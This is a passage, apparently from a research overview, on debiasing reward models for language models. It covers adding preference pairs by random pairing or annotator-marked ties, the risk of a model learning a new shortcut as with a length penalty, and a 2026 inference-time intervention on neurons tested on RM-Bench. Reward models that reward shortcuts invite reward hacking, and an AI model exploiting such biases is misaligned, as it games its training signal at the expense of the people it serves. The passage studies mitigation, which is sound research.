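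Adding pairs is better than removing them when data are scarce or the shortcut is unknown. Random pairing is the easiest method to start with, and using pairs that annotators marked as ties is promising but less tested. These results don't rule out that a reward model has learned a new bias in place of the old one, as happened with the length penalty.

Correcting a reward model at inference time avoids retraining. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) held fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons at typical values, but accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons changed by less than two points.
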